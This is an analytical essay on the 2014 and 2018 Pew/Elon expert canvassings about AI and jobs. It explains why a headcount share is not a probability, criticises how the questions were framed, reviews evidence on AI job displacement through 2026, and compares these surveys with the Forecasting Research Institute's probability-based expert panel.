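In the 2014 canvassing, 48% of respondents predicted a net loss of jobs by 2025. The organisers asked a forced-choice question, so respondents picked an answer without saying how sure they were. The 48% is therefore a share of respondents and not a probability forecast, which gives the chance that a defined event will happen by a certain date. It is easy to mistake for a 48% chance of a net loss because forecasters also express chances as percentages.

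### Why 48% is not a 48% chance

Suppose 48 of 100 respondents say "yes" and 52 say "no". If everyone who says "yes" puts the chance of a net loss at 60%, and everyone who says "no" puts it at 10%, the average is 34%. If the two groups put it at 90% and 40% instead, the average is 64%. The headline figure is 48% in both cases, but going by the average, a net loss looks unlikely in the first and likely in the second.

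If people pick the answer they consider more likely, a 48% "yes" vote is compatible with an average probability anywhere from 24% to 74%. The 2018 result was clearer, with 63% of respondents expecting most people to be better off, but the average chance that all respondents gave to that outcome could still be as low as 32% or as high as 81%.

A headcount also doesn't show how confident people are. In his review of the 2014 report, Doug Hill quoted Larry Gell, the head of a development agency, who was sure that companies would automate everything they could ("You can bet on it!"). Hill also quoted Bob Ubell, a vice dean at New York University, who thought it "far too soon to tell". If both men ticked an answer, their answers counted equally. An even split could come from confident experts who disagree with each other or from experts who are all unsure, and Frick's conclusion that nobody knew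 what would happen fits only the second case.

### Problems with the questions

John Markoff, the science writer whose comment Hill admired, told the organisers that they "didn't allow the answer that I feel strongly is accurate", namely "too hard to predict". He expected a vast displacement of labour, but pointed out that 15 years earlier nobody would have thought of search engine optimisation as a significant job category. The answer depended on the difference between jobs lost and jobs created, and he was unsure how many would be created. Pew Research Center printed his comment among the arguments for expecting new jobs, where a reader could easily mistake him for an optimist.

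The organisers also left important terms undefined, so two respondents who expected the same events by 2025 could have ticked different answers. The organisers did not name a country, although JP Rangaswami of Salesforce answered that the effects would vary from one economy to another. They gave no starting date for the count and no rule for deciding which jobs AI had created. Marjory Blumenthal, a policy analyst, warned that the wider effects "may not be strictly attributable to the uses of automation". Hal Varian's answer depended on what "displace" meant.

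The 2018 question had a different fault, which was that it combined human capacities, autonomy and being better off in a single choice, so some plausible futures fitted neither option. Someone who expected AI to leave most people poorer, but no less free, could not choose the pessimistic option without also predicting a loss of autonomy. The question also had no option for people who thought AI would make little difference. Pew Research Center lists 25 people as choosing neither option, and the percentages apparently exclude them. If the organisers had asked for probabilities, undecided respondents could have answered "50%" and stayed in the results.

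### Were the predictions themselves naive?

Erik Sofge raised a more basic objection in Popular Science (2014). He called the answers "pure techno-divination" and argued that technology experts who aren't roboticists ignore what it takes to build machines and put them to work. His main example was Stowe Boyd's prediction that by 2025 teenagers would no longer deliver pizza. Sofge said a delivery robot would have to find its own way and still cost less than a low-paid teenager. If it flew, regulators would have to let it fly without a pilot, because a pizza company would save nothing by replacing teenagers with licensed drone operators.

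Sofge made a similar argument about self-driving cars. The equipment in Google's test cars cost nearly $300,000, and the average car or light truck on US roads in 2013 was 11.4 years old. Even if manufacturers had begun selling driverless cars at once, many of the older vehicles would still have been in use in 2025.

Boyd had cited an estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that automation could affect up to half of all jobs. Sofge also criticised the two researchers for treating robot vacuum cleaners as a sign that machines could take over housework. He replied that people had bought about 10 million Roombas in 12 years, and that only someone who had never used one would think it could compete with a human cleaner.

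These are good arguments against Boyd, but Sofge was unfair to the respondents as a group. Jari Arkko of Ericsson wrote that some of the technologies would "take a long time to deploy in significant scale". Christopher Wilkinson, a retired European Union official, named errors and legal liability as major constraints. Pew listed slow technical progress and social or legal resistance as two of the five main arguments on the "no" side. Many respondents had therefore considered the obstacles that Sofge accused them of ignoring.

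Sofge was mostly right about timing. Boyd had predicted that autonomous vehicles would mean the "immediate end" of taxi and truck drivers. By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several US cities, but human drivers still did most of the work. Experts did not expect this to change quickly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute panel predicted that autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. Home robots were further behind, and robotic sex partners were not "a commonplace" in 2025. According to Robohub, the company 1X announced what it called the first "consumer-ready" humanoid robot for the home only that year.

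Vint Cerf, who wasn't a roboticist either, made much more accurate predictions. He thought self-driving cars "very likely by 2025" and expected people to hold conversations with computers and search engines. Both predictions came true. Cerf was mainly predicting which technologies would exist, while Boyd was predicting which would be everywhere. The obstacles on Sofge's list matter most for how fast a technology spreads.

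### Did AI displace more jobs than it created by 2025?

Scoring the 2014 question would require knowing how many jobs AI and robots had displaced and created by 2025. Official US statistics were not designed to show this. In *Workforce Automation* (2019), the US Government Accountability Office found that federal data "do not identify the causes of shifts in employment". If a company cuts 100 jobs, the statistics can show the loss, but not whether the cause was a robot, a recession or a competitor.

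As an indirect test, GAO checked whether workers in the occupations that Frey and Osborne had identified as open to automation had lost their jobs more often than other workers. It found no meaningful difference from 2010 to 2016, but warned that it could be too soon to see one.

GAO's interviews with companies show that counts of jobs lost and created depend heavily on definitions. A medical center that used robots to move linen and waste eliminated 17 positions but gave the workers other posts, so it displaced jobs but no workers. An appliance manufacturer used new technology to make parts it had previously bought, and added production jobs. Some of those jobs may have replaced jobs at its suppliers, in which case a count of jobs added across the whole economy should leave them out.

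More recent research does not support the worst fears of 2014. Murphy and colleagues, summarising studies from 2025, write that AI's overall effect on employment remained small, with some evidence of less entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to it. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs found that AI's effect on hiring was "clearly visible" but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

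This means the prediction of mass unemployment by 2025 failed, but even a small net loss of jobs would make the 48% right. Small net changes are also the hardest to measure.

Two more figures from Goldman Sachs show how the answer can change with the method of counting. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, the bank's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. They also estimated that construction employment tied to data centers had grown by 319,000 jobs more than the normal trend since 2022. Subtracting the layoffs from the construction jobs gives a net gain of 111,000 jobs, which supports the answer "no".

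Lichtenberg warns that the two numbers aren't comparable, and there are several reasons to distrust the subtraction:

- **Jobs that nobody filled.** The 208,000 leaves out hiring freezes and posts that companies didn't refill. As of June 2026, Goldman estimated that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. At that rate, it would take 29 months to cancel out the 319,000.
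- **Temporary work.** Construction jobs end when the building is finished. Cerf would presumably have counted them, since his argument was that someone has to make the new devices. A respondent thinking of lasting jobs might not.
- **Companies' explanations.** Employers may blame AI for cuts that they would have made anyway, which would make the 208,000 too high.
- **Dates and scope.** Both counts run past 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 alone. Neither count covers the years before 2022, and a tally of layoffs blamed on AI may miss jobs lost to factory robots.

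It seems that nobody can score the question as the organisers wrote it, though events by 2025 were closer to what most of the "no" side described. Some of the pessimists may have been early, but their forecasts would still be wrong because the question had a deadline. Cameron (2026) reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that Goldman expects "AI displacement" to have a larger impact after 2027.

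We would learn little about the quality of the 48% even from a clear outcome. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated chance and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower scores are better. Treated as a probability, 48% would score 0.27 if there was a net loss and 0.23 if there wasn't. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would score 0.25 either way. A forecast of 90% would score 0.01 or 0.81, so its score would depend much more on the outcome.

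### What the organisers say the canvassings are for

Sofge also complained that people rarely go back to check bad predictions or own up to them. The organisers have checked their experts' predictions at least once, for Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020), when they looked at eight predictions from earlier rounds and interviewed nine of the experts again. Lee Rainie announced the review in Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020) and said that most of the experts' predictions had been "striking in their accuracy".

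The results were more mixed than that. In the 2009–10 round, 81% of respondents agreed that the internet would have enhanced human intelligence by 2020. The organisers found evidence for and against this, and Jamais Cascio, who had argued for the optimistic view, said he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. Virtual reality spread less than some experts expected. Other answers held up better, including those of the 57% who doubted that English would displace other languages online. The organisers also credited Boyd with foreseeing, in 2011, how closely technology companies and governments would become entangled.

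The organisers themselves chose the eight predictions they discussed, although the 2009–10 round alone had offered ten scenarios. They did not score the outcomes, and none of the eight predictions concerned AI and jobs. An outsider's blog post, *Predictions Ten Years Later*, judged the 2004 round more harshly, saying that a significant share of the 1,286 experts got many of the predictions wrong. In that round, 66% had expected at least one devastating cyberattack within ten years, and the blogger did not think that large thefts of credit card numbers qualified. Someone with a looser definition of "devastating" could have marked the prediction correct.

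The organisers' main defence is that accuracy was never the chief aim. Elon University thanks respondents for "identifying the key issues to attend to today" so that people can plan for a better future. This focus on issues goes back to the project's model, *Forecasting the Telephone*, in which Ithiel de Sola Pool compared early predictions about the telephone with what happened. Elon's first study, in 2001–02, applied his approach to several hundred predictions about the internet, which, according to Elon University, the researchers sorted into themes such as security, education and the economy. Pew Research Center explained in the first canvassing report, in 2005, that reading the old predictions had inspired the organisers to collect new ones.

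This is a good defence of the written answers. A planner can learn from an unlikely danger that only one respondent noticed, and a warning may be useful because people act on it and prevent the outcome. Seth Finkelstein, a programmer who answered in 2014, wrote that the effect of automation on jobs was "not a technological consequence; rather it's a political choice". If a government had read the pessimists' answers and retrained millions of workers in time, it would make no sense to fault the pessimists for being wrong.

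The defence is weaker for the headline figures. A planner who wants a list of issues doesn't need to know that 48% of respondents ticked "yes", yet the organisers put such percentages at the front of their reports. Rainie also praised the experts' accuracy in 2020. Anyone who credits the canvassings for correct predictions has to count the wrong ones against them too.

### Asking experts for probabilities

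The organisers could instead have asked questions like those the Forecasting Research Institute puts to its panel. Murphy and colleagues put questions to 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. The researchers decide in advance how to judge each outcome, and they pay participants partly according to their accuracy.

For many questions, experts give a range as well as a best guess. When the panel estimated what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the median expert gave a middle estimate of 18% and a lower estimate of 9%, meaning a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. Such answers let the researchers separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts, and they found that each accounted for about half of the variation. The 48% and 52% from 2014 do not allow that calculation.

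Murphy and colleagues also note that Pew's 2025 survey of conference experts asked for opinions about AI's impact over the next 20 years without defining measurable outcomes. The Elon center came closer to a forecast with its 2024 question about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, but the answer options were phrases such as "somewhat likely", which one person may take to mean 55% and another 80%.

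Asking for numbers doesn't prevent every misunderstanding. In one question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match when the time came. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute then reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is the same mistake as reading the 48% as a chance. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that this is like treating a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance of winning.

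In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal worked out how far apart the two numbers could be. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, but expects some of the panel to misjudge it, might do best to predict that about 35% will choose "rapid". At least one participant admitted misreading the question, so it is unclear what the 23% measures. Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" description assumed a lot of progress and that respondents had no way to choose less, much as Markoff had found an option missing in 2014. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covered slower progress too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

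By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its wording to say that experts expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Co-author Ezra Karger added that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the other results could stand, and suggested asking experts in future both how likely they think rapid progress is and how they expect the panel to vote. The institute could then report the first answer as a probability and use the second to check the experts' accuracy.
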